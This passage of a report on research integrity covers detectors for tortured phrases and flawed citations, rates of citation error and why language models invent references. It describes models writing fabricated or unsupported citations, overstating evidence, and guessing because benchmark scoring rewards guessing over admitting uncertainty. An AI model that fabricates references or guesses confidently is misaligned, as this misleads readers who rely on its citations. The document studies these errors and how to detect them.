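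Somebody then has to read the paper and judge whether it is problematic or genuine. If it is problematic, the reader posts a comment on PubPeer, where authors and editors can see it. This work is slow, and by October 2021 readers had confirmed 744 of the 2,088 papers on the screener's lists, while the other 1,344 had not yet been checked.

Reading the flagged papers also matters because the screener searches so many. If one honest paper in 10,000 crossed the threshold by accident, 130 million papers would produce 13,000 false positives, about half the number of papers on the current list.

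### Flagged papers and retractions

On 21 September 2026 the Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* showed 26,346 flagged papers from the 50 publishers with the highest retraction rates. The publishers had retracted 9,327 of them, or 35%. These eight had the most flagged papers:

| Publisher | Flagged | Retracted | Share retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46% |
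| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25% |
| Elsevier | 2,965 | 1,315 | 44% |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8% |
| Wiley | 1,269 | 511 | 40% |
| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1% |
| Hindawi | 857 | 759 | 89% |
| IOP Publishing | 438 | 335 | 76% |

Some publishers mark retractions on their own sites without telling Crossref, so the true shares are somewhat higher. Retraction rates also vary widely within a single publisher. Springer Nature has retracted 194 of 206 flagged papers in the journal *Multimedia Tools and Applications*, but 8 of 724 in the book series *Lecture Notes in Networks and Systems*. A retraction is only partly independent evidence that a flag was right, because many publishers use the screener.

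IOP Publishing has retracted nearly 100 old conference papers from three series, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). One paper discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", meaning smart grids and smart homes.

The worst single event in an earlier count was an IEEE conference on wireless communication held in Ethiopia in January 2024. In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac found tortured phrases in 260 of the conference's 324 papers, with an average of 11 each. Of the 134 listed reviewers, 31 had themselves written papers that drew integrity complaints on PubPeer. By February 2025, IEEE had attached an expression of concern, a warning that a paper may be unreliable, to only 15 of the 260. The screener now lists 418 flagged papers from the conference and marks them all as retracted. That is more than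 the 324 papers Swart and colleagues counted in total, so the two counts must define the proceedings differently.

### Searching the article itself

The screener covers only published papers in Dimensions, so editors can't use it to check submissions. At the Peer Review Congress, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues presented a detector that needs no database (*Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*). It turns the fingerprints into regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match several forms of a phrase, and applies them directly to an article's text.

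The team tested it on Hindawi papers from 2020 to 2022. It flagged 2,455 papers, including 507 that the screener had missed even though it used essentially the same list of phrases. But it missed roughly 900 that the screener had found.

So far the team has checked the top 200 results. In 100 of them, both detectors found a listed phrase in the same article. Another 48 were false positives, which the team traced to the way Dimensions indexes figures and special characters and to faults in the screener's queries. The remaining 52 were false negatives. Some came from flaws in the fingerprint list, and others occurred because the new detector skips figures, tables and references.

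These 200 results were not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate for the rest. A "true positive" here means only that the phrase appears in the article, not that the author copied anything. The screener had flagged 3,400 Hindawi papers from those years, yet its retraction table lists only 857 for the publisher. Most of the 3,400 probably had too few phrases to cross the usual threshold.

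### Papers with feet of clay

Garbled text and bad references often appear together. IOP Publishing reported "considerable citation manipulation" when it retracted 350 conference papers in a case that involved tortured phrases, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). Sage's reasons for retracting 34 papers in August 2026 included both problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026).

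The Problematic Paper Screener's *'Feet of Clay' Detector* flags a paper if at least one of its references has been retracted, carries an expression of concern or appears on one of the screener's other lists. A paper with no tortured phrases of its own can therefore be flagged for citing a paper that contains them.

By February 2026 this detector had flagged 1.12 million papers, which cited about 12,000 annulled studies (Times Higher Education, *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar*, 2026). The number of flagged papers is hard to interpret because one retracted reference in a list of 50 may not matter. A stricter count, of papers with five or more retracted references, is more useful. In January 2025 only about 5,000 of the 764,000 papers flagged by then had that many (Cabanac, *Problematic Paper Screener*, 2025).

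A 2012 materials science paper by Ali Nazari topped the list. Journals have retracted 33 of its 51 references, and Nazari wrote 32 of those, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. In another case, Springer Nature retracted a chapter on lung cancer two months after publication because it cited 64 studies that journals had retracted or marked with an expression of concern, though its authors disagreed. Retraction seems reasonable when a paper's conclusions depend on such studies, but the detector only counts references and doesn't assess how the paper uses them.

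The screener has other detectors for bad references. Citejacked looks for citations to hijacked journals, fraudulent copies that use a real journal's name. A search for the name also finds citations to the genuine journal, so *Improper legitimization of hijacked journals through citations* (2022) checked every result manually. The "Suspect" list includes an article on animal communication that 1,690 papers cite, mostly inappropriately, and the words "INVALID CITATION", an apparent software error that remains in 1,524 papers.

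Two older detectors search for the output of SCIgen and Mathgen, programs that assemble nonsense papers from stock sentences. SCIgen began as a student joke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but by January 2025 the screener had found more than 280 papers written with it. The remaining detectors list retracted papers and expressions of concern, or look for errors in gene sequences and cell lines.

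### False alarms and missed papers

Many fingerprints have legitimate uses. *Corvus corone* is on the list as a possible garbling of "crow search algorithm", but it is also the scientific name of the carrion crow, and the search returns 4,621 papers. Papers about tortured phrases also contain them. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many that its author expects the screener to flag it and a human reader to clear it.

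*Copy Editors Can Play a Role in the Detection and Elimination* (2024) lists machine translation as a common cause of tortured phrases, whereas *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* says they don't come from being a non-native speaker. A translation program can choose the wrong word for a technical term, so one odd phrase is weak evidence of misconduct. Cabanac accepts this in The Transmitter's *publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*, but the autism paper contained 25 tortured phrases. Some authors defend such phrases as a way to avoid "unintentional plagiarism", which comes close to admitting that they disguised copied text.

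The screener also misses a lot. It can search only text that Dimensions has indexed, and its first phrases came mainly from computer science. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) tries to extend its coverage to those fields, with the help of a political scientist who had been reporting examples. Even a complete list would reveal only a small part of what mills produce. *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de fake science* reports that problematic papers found this way made up 3 in 10,000 papers in 2021, far below any estimate for mill papers.

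A fixed list can't catch a synonym that nobody has reported yet. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, instead look for improbable wording. They use SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Their program hides each token of a phrase in turn, asks the model how probable the hidden token was, and averages the logarithms:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

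The program flags any phrase that scores below −8. For example, a phrase whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0005 scores about −8.4. The program may also wrongly flag genuine but rare terms, because they get low scores too.

The program then tries to recover the original term from the most similar sentence in a likely source document. It succeeded for 71 of 300 test sentences (23.67%). The test was easier than a real investigation, because each sentence came with the correct source.

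### After the spinners

Language models can rewrite a copied paragraph without damaging its technical terms. If paper mills switch to these models, new tortured phrases should become rarer even if copying does not.

There are some signs of this, but none is conclusive. The number of flagged papers rose from nearly 19,000 in January 2025 to about 25,000 in February 2026, but by no more than about 2,000 in the next seven months. These totals include old papers caught by new fingerprints, so the slowdown may partly reflect less searching. The 50 venues with the most flagged papers include two conferences from 2024 but none from 2025 or 2026. That also fits a decline, although recent proceedings have had less time to reach the databases. The Ethiopian conference took place 14 months after ChatGPT's release, so at least some authors were slow to change tools.

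Cabanac has suggested that language models may eventually produce tortured phrases themselves as more papers containing them appear. For now, researchers looking for careless use of chatbots search for text that authors copied from a chatbot by mistake, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot" or "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. The screener had found more than 70 papers containing such text by January 2025.

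A leftover chatbot phrase is good evidence that nobody read the text carefully, but an author can easily delete it, and searches for such phrases also produce false positives. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports one match for "as of my last knowledge update" in 2020 and 136 in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so many of those 136 matches probably have another explanation.

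Other researchers count words that chatbots overuse. "Underscore" and its variants appeared in 3.6% of open-access papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, in 2022 and in about 20% in 2024, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025). If 3.6% of the 2024 papers would have used the word without chatbots, they make up nearly one in five of the papers containing it. In the rest, the authors may have used a chatbot only to improve their English, which some publishers allow if authors disclose it.

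Word counts also become less useful once people know which words are counted. Geng and Trotta, in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much less common in abstracts soon after researchers pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", a less noticeable word that chatbots also use often, continued to become more common.

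## Real references that are irrelevant or do not support the text

A paper can have a bad reference list even if it contains no tortured phrases or leftover chatbot text. When a cited work exists, a checker has to find out both whether it is relevant to the paper and whether it supports the sentence that cites it, because a reference can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) describes a medical paper that said drinking alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer and cited an article by Lowe. Lowe's article is about that cancer, but it deals with treatment and never mentions causes. A reference can also support its sentence and still be padding. In the invented paragraph about nurses, Marrow's study of cement deliveries supports its sentence, which says only that scheduling is an active field, but that sentence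 is irrelevant to a paper on nurses' sleep.

*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts citations with six labels. The examples below all use the claim "Blue light in the evening delays sleep in nurses by 40 minutes".

| Label | What the cited work might contain | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A study of cement deliveries | Major |
| Peripheral | A survey of nurses' sleep that never mentions light | Major |
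| Misreported | A delay of 14 minutes | Major |
| Contradicted | Earlier sleep after blue light | Major |
| Partially supported | A delay of 40 minutes, but only in nurses over 50 | Minor |
| Accurate | A delay of 40 minutes in nurses generally | None |

Some citations could fit more than one label. The invented paper cites Tilby's study of teenagers for a claim about nurses. That claim could be labeled partially supported, because it applies a real finding to a different group, or the citation could be labeled peripheral, because Tilby did not study nurses. Three trained annotators applied the labels to 1,444 citations, and their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

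### Scoring relevance

A program can estimate relevance by comparing two texts, for example the passage that cites a work and the work's abstract. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual way to compare the lists a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

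The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Texts on the same subject score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

As a simplified example, suppose three numbers represent each abstract: (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) for the nursing paper, (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) for Tilby's and (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) for Marrow's. The cosine similarity to the nursing abstract is then 0.98 for Tilby's and 0.31 for Marrow's. A program that flags every score below 0.5 catches Marrow's paper, which is padding, but misses Tilby's, which does not support the text.

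The result depends on which part of the citing paper the program uses. In this example, it used the abstract. If it had used the citing sentence, Marrow's paper would probably have passed, because the authors wrote a sentence about scheduling and cement so that they could cite it. Some padded references have no citing sentence. In the papers that Ibrahim and colleagues obtained from a citation seller, the text never mentioned most of the listed references. A program can find these without measuring relevance, by looking for entries that the text does not cite.

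Sound references can also get low scores. A sleep researcher who uses a statistical test may cite the paper that introduced it, and that paper's abstract will be about probability, not sleep. A background citation in an introduction, such as one on hospital staffing costs, has the same problem. Eggleton points out that a reference that looks irrelevant may concern a similar application or have a misleading title. Titles matter most when a database has no abstract for the work, and a title like "The mystery of the phantom reference" gives a program little information about the work's subject.

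A relevance score may miss bought citations if the buyer works in the same field as the citing papers. It would probably have missed the ones that Ibrahim and colleagues bought, because both the citing and the cited papers were about fake news.

Researchers often test detectors on references they planted themselves. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) doubled the reference lists of half the papers in a computer science set, adding papers by collaborators of each paper's authors, papers from the same journal, and papers from unrelated fields. About a third of all references in such a set are planted, which is presumably a far higher share than an ordinary journal receives. The papers from unrelated fields are also easier to spot than most references a citation seller would place. The other two kinds may be on topic, so a detector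 also needs data on their authors and journals.

Publishers already use tools that look for irrelevant references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes Veracity, Grounded AI's program for flagging references that are invalid or irrelevant, or that cite retracted work. IOP Publishing uses it to screen submissions to its journals. The publisher Frontiers has built its own tool, which flags potential reference problems in about 5% of submitted manuscripts, a figure that combines irrelevant, retracted and non-existent works. Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, warned that some flags are wrong, which makes it hard to say how common any one type is.

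### Checking support by hand

Researchers measure how often references fail to support the text by selecting references from published articles, obtaining the cited works and comparing each work with every passage that cites it. Medical researchers have done this since the 1980s. They call each passage a quotation, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

In the latest meta-analysis, Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 of these studies, with 32,074 quotations from 22 medical fields. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%) and that 8.0% contain a major error (6.4–10.0%). Definitions vary somewhat between studies, but a major error usually means the quotation seriously misrepresents the source or the source doesn't support the claim at all, as with Lowe's article on cancer treatment.

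The 16.9% also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding first reported in another paper. The claim may be correct, but the reader has to follow another reference to check it, and the wrong researchers get the credit.

Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015) had put the total quotation error rate much higher, at 25.4%, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. Mogull arrived at a lower figure soon afterwards.

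| Review | Studies | Quotations with any error | With a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | 14.5% | about 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 16.9% | 8.0% |

The error rate reported in 2025 is lower than the one from 2015 because it was calculated differently, not because authors became more careful. Many of the original studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references checked, although an article may cite the same reference several times. If an article cites 100 references 156 times and contains 25 errors, the error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 result per quotation, it fell to 17.0%. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* still starts from the older estimate of 25%.

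The new figure may be somewhat too low. Of the 46 studies, 22 did not report the number of quotations, so Baethge and Jergas assumed 1.56 per reference, the average in the studies that did. The error rate was 12.7% in those 22 studies and 21.5% in the other 24. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a true rate of around a fifth is plausible.

Error rates also vary widely between studies. A new study of the same kind would probably find a rate between 5% and 46% (the 95% prediction interval). Journals with higher impact factors had only slightly lower error rates. There is no sign of improvement over time, although the data would also fit a fall from 17% to 13% over ten years, or a rise from 17% to 20%.

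At these rates, a paper with 45 references, each cited 1.56 times on average, would have about 70 quotations. Twelve would be wrong, including five or six with major errors. An earlier study by Baethge rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the paper's message, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible. But a wrong quotation doesn't make the claim false, since another source may support it. It doesn't prove misconduct either, because the author may have misread the source, or moved a sentence during revision and left the reference behind.

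*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) found more errors. It examined how later articles cited 100 highly cited biomedical papers, and 39% of the 3,063 citations were inaccurate. Authors may be especially careless with famous papers, which they can cite from memory or copy from another reference list. The researchers may also have been stricter, so the 39% should not be applied to the literature as a whole.

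All these figures are based on far less data than those for non-existent references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), researchers led by Maxim Topaz checked whether the works cited in 97.1 million references exist. That is about 3,000 times the number of quotations in the 46 hand-checked studies, which cover only medicine and nothing later than 2022. A program can quickly look up a title, but a person has to read the source to judge whether it supports a claim.

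Major quotation errors are nevertheless so much more common than non-existent references that better data are unlikely to reverse the order. Topaz's group found 4,406 non-existent references, or one in 22,000. Even if the group missed nine out of ten, the true rate would be about one in 2,200, still far below the rate of major quotation errors.

The evidence on padded references is even weaker. The quotation studies give no rate for them, because the raters asked whether a source supports its sentence, and padded references often accompany sentences too vague to be wrong. Baethge and Jergas explicitly leave aside whether authors chose appropriate works to cite. Frontiers' combined 5% is the closest figure to a prevalence estimate, but it counts flagged manuscripts, not references confirmed to be irrelevant.

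### From a sentence to a verdict

Automated checking follows the same steps as checking by hand. The program isolates the claim, obtains the source, finds the relevant passage and judges whether the passage supports the claim.

The first step is harder than it looks, because a sentence often contains more than the cited work is supposed to support. Take another invented sentence:

> Hospitals should dim their corridors, because blue light delays sleep and lowers melatonin (Tilby 2012), and amber glasses are a nuisance.

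The recommendation about corridors and the complaint about glasses are the citing authors' own. Before the citation is checked, He and colleagues have a language model rewrite the sentence as "The study found that blue light delays sleep and lowers melatonin". This removes the recommendation and the complaint, makes Tilby's study the subject, and joins the two remaining claims with "and" so that the program checks both. Without this step, a program may mark the citation as wrong because Tilby never mentions corridors.

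The program then looks for the source's full text. An abstract may show that the paper is about sleep, but melatonin levels might appear only in a table or in the results.

To find the relevant passage, He and colleagues split the source into sentences and give them all to a language model, which selects up to ten. Language models sometimes reword what they are supposed to copy, so another program matches each selected sentence to the original and discards any it cannot find. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name whose search takes less computation. It uses cosine similarity to select the ten paragraphs closest to the citing sentence. A second model narrows these to three, which the system cuts into overlapping windows of three sentences.

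BibAgent then gives each window and the citing sentence to a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that the window implies the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. BibAgent accepts the citation if the probability of implication is above 0.9 for any window, and reports an error if the probability of contradiction is. If neither probability is above 0.9 for any window, it adds the sentences before and after the citation and tries again.

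Only the remaining doubtful cases go to a large language model, which answers each one several times. BibAgent takes the majority answer, or returns "undecidable" if the majority is below 60%. Since most citations never reach this stage, BibAgent processes 45–79% less text than a system that gives the whole paper to a large model.

### How accurate the checkers are

He and colleagues tested their system on real mistakes. They took their 1,444 citations from articles in information science and kept 144 for the final test. Most of the citations were accurate, so a program could score well by approving everything. They therefore used macro F1, which weighs the three outcomes (accurate, minor error and major error) equally. For each outcome, precision is the share of the program's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds:

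F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the three outcomes. If 80 of 100 citations are accurate, a program that labels all 100 as accurate is right 80% of the time but has a macro F1 of 0.30.

The best automatic result was 0.69, with the small OpenAI models GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. An older design that does not rewrite claims reached 0.60 with GPT-5-mini. When people rewrote the claims and chose the evidence, the same model reached 0.75, so finding the right passage is only part of the difficulty.

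Nine older models that the team trained for the task did considerably better with passages that the system had selected from the full text (an average of 0.55) than with abstracts alone (0.44). Checking a citation costs about 1.2 US cents, so checking all 70 in a typical paper would cost less than a dollar.

Larger models might do better, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is bigger than GPT-5-mini, reached only 0.36. The models received instructions but no worked examples, which may have suited some better than others. The test had 144 citations, so a few different answers would change the scores noticeably.

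Li and colleagues report much higher figures, but their test was easier in important ways. They chose one highly cited paper from each of 254 fields and had a language model write 25 false citations to each, 6,350 in all, which a second model and experts checked. To prevent models from answering from memory, they used only papers about which a panel of models could not answer any of ten detailed questions. These are the scores with four of the underlying models, in per cent:

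| Model | Whole source in one prompt | BibAgent with full text | Web search, source paywalled | BibAgent, source paywalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 98.8 | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 94.8 | 22.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 54.8 | 80.2 | 2.1 | 54.2 |

Each system had three attempts at every citation and succeeded if at least one gave both the right verdict and the right explanation. An editor normally gets one answer, and would not know which to believe if given three. If the attempts were independent, a score of 80.3% would mean a success rate of only 42% per attempt. Attempts at the same citation are probably not independent, so the rate per attempt is between 42% and 80%.

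The other difficulty is that every citation in the test was false, so the test measures how many errors BibAgent catches but not its false positive rate. An editor needs both figures. If 8% of quotations contain a major error and a checker catches 90% of those, 39% of its flags would be wrong at a false positive rate of 5%, and 72% at a rate of 20%.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write and check papers. To test the citation checker, the developers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper. For example, they made a sentence about "robust loss functions", a technique for training on faulty data, cite a paper on a different technique for the same problem. In three runs, the checker caught every changed citation and flagged none of the others.

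That result is encouraging because it shows that current models can tell apart two papers on closely related subjects. But a deliberately redirected citation has a definite right answer, whereas many real errors are matters of degree, such as a slightly overstated finding. The 0.69 on real citations is therefore a better guide to what an editor can expect, though the best models now available might improve on it.

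### When the source is behind a paywall

Many cited papers are available only to subscribers. In the BibAgent test, models that could search the web for a copy or a summary got at most 36% right. They often found an incomplete text or another version of the paper and based an explanation on it.

When BibAgent cannot read a source, it examines what other papers say about it. It collects openly available papers that cite the source, extracts the claim that each attributes to it, and groups similar claims into statements. A statement's weight γ depends on how influential the papers behind it are. A paper's influence is 60% its citation rank within its field and 40% its journal's rank. A language model then compares each statement with the claim under test and gives it a vote v of +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The result is the weighted sum:

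V = v₁γ₁ + v₂γ₂ + … + vₖγₖ

The weights add up to 1. If a statement with weight 0.6 supports the claim, one with weight 0.3 is neutral and one with weight 0.1 contradicts it, V is 0.5. BibAgent accepts the citation if V is above 0.3, reports an error if V is below −0.3, and otherwise leaves the case undecided. It also leaves the case undecided if it finds fewer than six citing papers.

This works only if the other papers describe the source correctly. He and colleagues mention a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letter concerned hospital patients, but later authors widely cited it as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. If the letter were behind a paywall and a new paper repeated that claim, most of the papers citing the letter would agree with the claim, and BibAgent would probably approve the citation. Li and colleagues acknowledge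 that their method can reproduce shared misconceptions and may favour prestigious journals.

The paywall test also favored the method, because it used only the 3,810 simpler errors and sources that were heavily cited for their age. An obscure paper may not have six openly available papers citing it, in which case BibAgent would leave citations of it for a person to check.

### Text written with language models

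Language models may increase the number of references that don't support the text, because they can produce a fluent claim and attach a real paper on roughly the right subject. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations to real works are a bigger problem than non-existent ones, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them. His view of detection seems too pessimistic given the results above. He may well be right that these citations are the bigger problem, but the evidence so far is indirect.

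Some citations that don't support the text come from chatbots. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which 50–90% of answers from seven language models were not fully supported by their sources. This range is hard to compare with the 16.9% for medical papers, because an answer counts as a failure if any part of it lacks support. Authors may also correct a chatbot's text before they publish it.

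*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested GPT and Gemini on a task closer to scholarly writing, drafting updates to a treatment guideline for a rare lymphoma. Researchers found 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's. GPT took the wrong data from a study 15 times, and both models tended to overstate the evidence, for instance by calling a modest benefit "practice-changing". Gemini got 20 of the 23 study results it stated explicitly right, and GPT 16 of 26. These are serious error rates for a medical guideline, but the study had no drafts by human experts for comparison, so it doesn't show that the models did worse than people.

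Other tests check only the bibliographic details. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of the references ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic guidelines had entirely correct details. The researchers call this an upper limit on the share that are reliable, since a reference with correct details may still be irrelevant or fail to support the claim.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of published papers, covering 69,209 health informatics articles. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise abstracts that a language model had rewritten and applied it to articles published after ChatGPT's release. The articles it identified had longer reference lists than the others from that period, and their references covered a wider range of topics.

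Feng and colleagues measured that range with Rao–Stirling diversity, which multiplies the shares of references on every pair of topics by the distance between the topics, then adds up the results. A list entirely about sleep scores 0. If a tenth of the references are about logistics, at a distance of 0.9 from sleep, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.16. Padding a list with unrelated papers would raise the score, but so would reading more widely with a chatbot's help, and Feng and colleagues did not check whether the additional references were relevant or supported the text. The classifier used only abstracts, so it could not detect whether a model had chosen any of the references. Authors from countries where English is not the main language were more common in the group that used language models, and their citing habits may have differed already.

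## How language models produce references to works that do not exist

A language model can cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. It can also write a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, using the same process that produces the rest of its text.

### Continuing a pattern

References follow a rigid format, in which a year usually follows the authors and a journal usually follows the title. A model learns this format thoroughly because its training corpus contains many millions of references. It learns much less about any one paper, whose details may occur only a few times. Without search, it can't check a list of publications, so it fills each field with something probable, given the request and the fields it has already written.

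In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a reference to a paper that does not exist, though most parts of the reference resemble something real.

| Field | What the model wrote | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., and Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who published together in 2007 |
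| Year | 2010 | Nothing in particular |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | A 2005 paper whose title also begins "RFM and CLV" |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Volume and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | Volume 9 appeared in 2008, so volume 12 is about right for 2010 |

The model writes from left to right. After "Chitturi", the name "Raghunathan" becomes more probable, presumably because the two appear together in the training data. The request makes "RFM" a likely start for the title, and the real 2005 paper makes "and CLV" a likely continuation. Each step is plausible given the ones before it, but the model does not check the finished entry against a record of existing works.

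The model could have said that it didn't know, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests of language models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under this scoring, a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average, and declining to answer earns 0. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would earn 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, and declining would be the better choice.

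### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and colleagues also give a statistical reason to expect errors, even from a model trained on an error-free corpus. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which a model cannot infer from patterns. The names of a paper's coauthors are nearly as arbitrary.

It builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen citations are to works cited only once in that sample. The chance that the next citation is to a work not yet seen is then about 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%. A model that matches the proportions of its training text will also refer to works it has never seen about 20% of the time. But it can't distinguish the real ones from countless plausible alternatives, so it will nearly always be wrong about them.

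The formal result says that, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the share of the model's answers that are wrong.
- N is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer.
- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- E is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).
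- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. δ is the difference between how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in the training data.

For a model fresh from its main training, δ should be small, because otherwise simply rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions of text. Suppose δ is zero and a corpus contains 100 million references, 20% of them to works it mentions only once. The term 2/E is practically zero because so many wrong references are possible. The next term is (35 + 110.5) ÷ 10,000, or about 1.5%, so at least 18.5% of the model's references will be wrong.

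This is an average over questions, weighted by how often each one comes up in the training data. A user who asks only about obscure papers should expect more errors. The bound also doesn't apply to a model whose developers have since trained it to decline when unsure, because declining makes δ large.

The errors that the theorem shows to be unavoidable concern works missing from the corpus, and the works that appear in it once serve only to estimate how many are missing. A single appearance doesn't make an error unavoidable, because a model with perfect memory could still reproduce the reference. Real models seldom do, which adds further errors.

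In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent references, since publications tend to appear more than once in training data. That is right for a paper with 500 citations, but a paper with one or two may appear only on its journal's website and in a couple of reference lists, and a paywalled or very recent one may not appear at all. The statistical argument therefore explains invented references on obscure subjects fairly well, but not errors about well-known papers.

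### How many citations are enough

Niimi tested whether models reproduce highly cited papers more accurately. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and Niimi looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. Judging by the average scores, only about 17 of the other 81 were correct in every detail.

Among those 81 papers, the more citations a paper had, the more closely the model's entry matched the real one (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Above roughly 1,000 citations, the entries matched almost word for word. Niimi also reports that records above the median of 818 citations scored 1.245 out of 2 on average, and the rest 0.725. That comparison is less convincing because invented papers have no citations, so all 19 of them probably fell in the lower group and would account for most of the gap.

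One hundred records from one model are not much evidence, but the pattern fits other results. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which how often GPT-4o invented references varied sharply with how familiar the topic was. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that models favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do. A model free to choose any paper on a broad topic can therefore stick to famous ones, so a test of this kind will make it look more reliable than it would be on a narrow question.

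### Author names and the neurons behind them

Models get some parts of a reference wrong much more often than others. Chen and colleagues had nine fairly small open models write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, and checked each field against OpenAlex and the web. Author lists were wrong most often. When asked for 15 references at a time, the best model got 13% of author lists right, compared with about 40% of titles, years and venues (the journal or conference). Only 8% of its references were completely correct.

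Accuracy was highest for the first two references in each answer and fell sharply after that. The citation style made no difference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 other models in which the number of references requested had no consistent effect, so the drop may depend on the model.

A paper's coauthors are harder for a language model to guess than its journal, which the subject often suggests. The first author is easier to get right than the others, probably because many texts give only "Ma et al." In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title, year and first author of a real paper, but listed four wrong coauthors.

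Chen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the best model they tested. The probe predicted whether the reference field the model was writing was wrong. Given one wrong and one correct example of the same field, it rated the wrong one as more likely to be an error 81–92% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore contains signs of an error even when its answer sounds confident. But a probe trained on one field did little better than chance on the others.

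They also searched for the individual neurons involved in these errors. The model has about 1.77 million neurons, which are small computing units. For each field, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted errors from the activity of as few neurons as possible. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that were selected in more than 60% of runs and were more active during errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 78 for authors and between 30 and 129 for each of the other fields. They then multiplied the output of these neurons by four, or by zero to switch them off, and had the model write new references.

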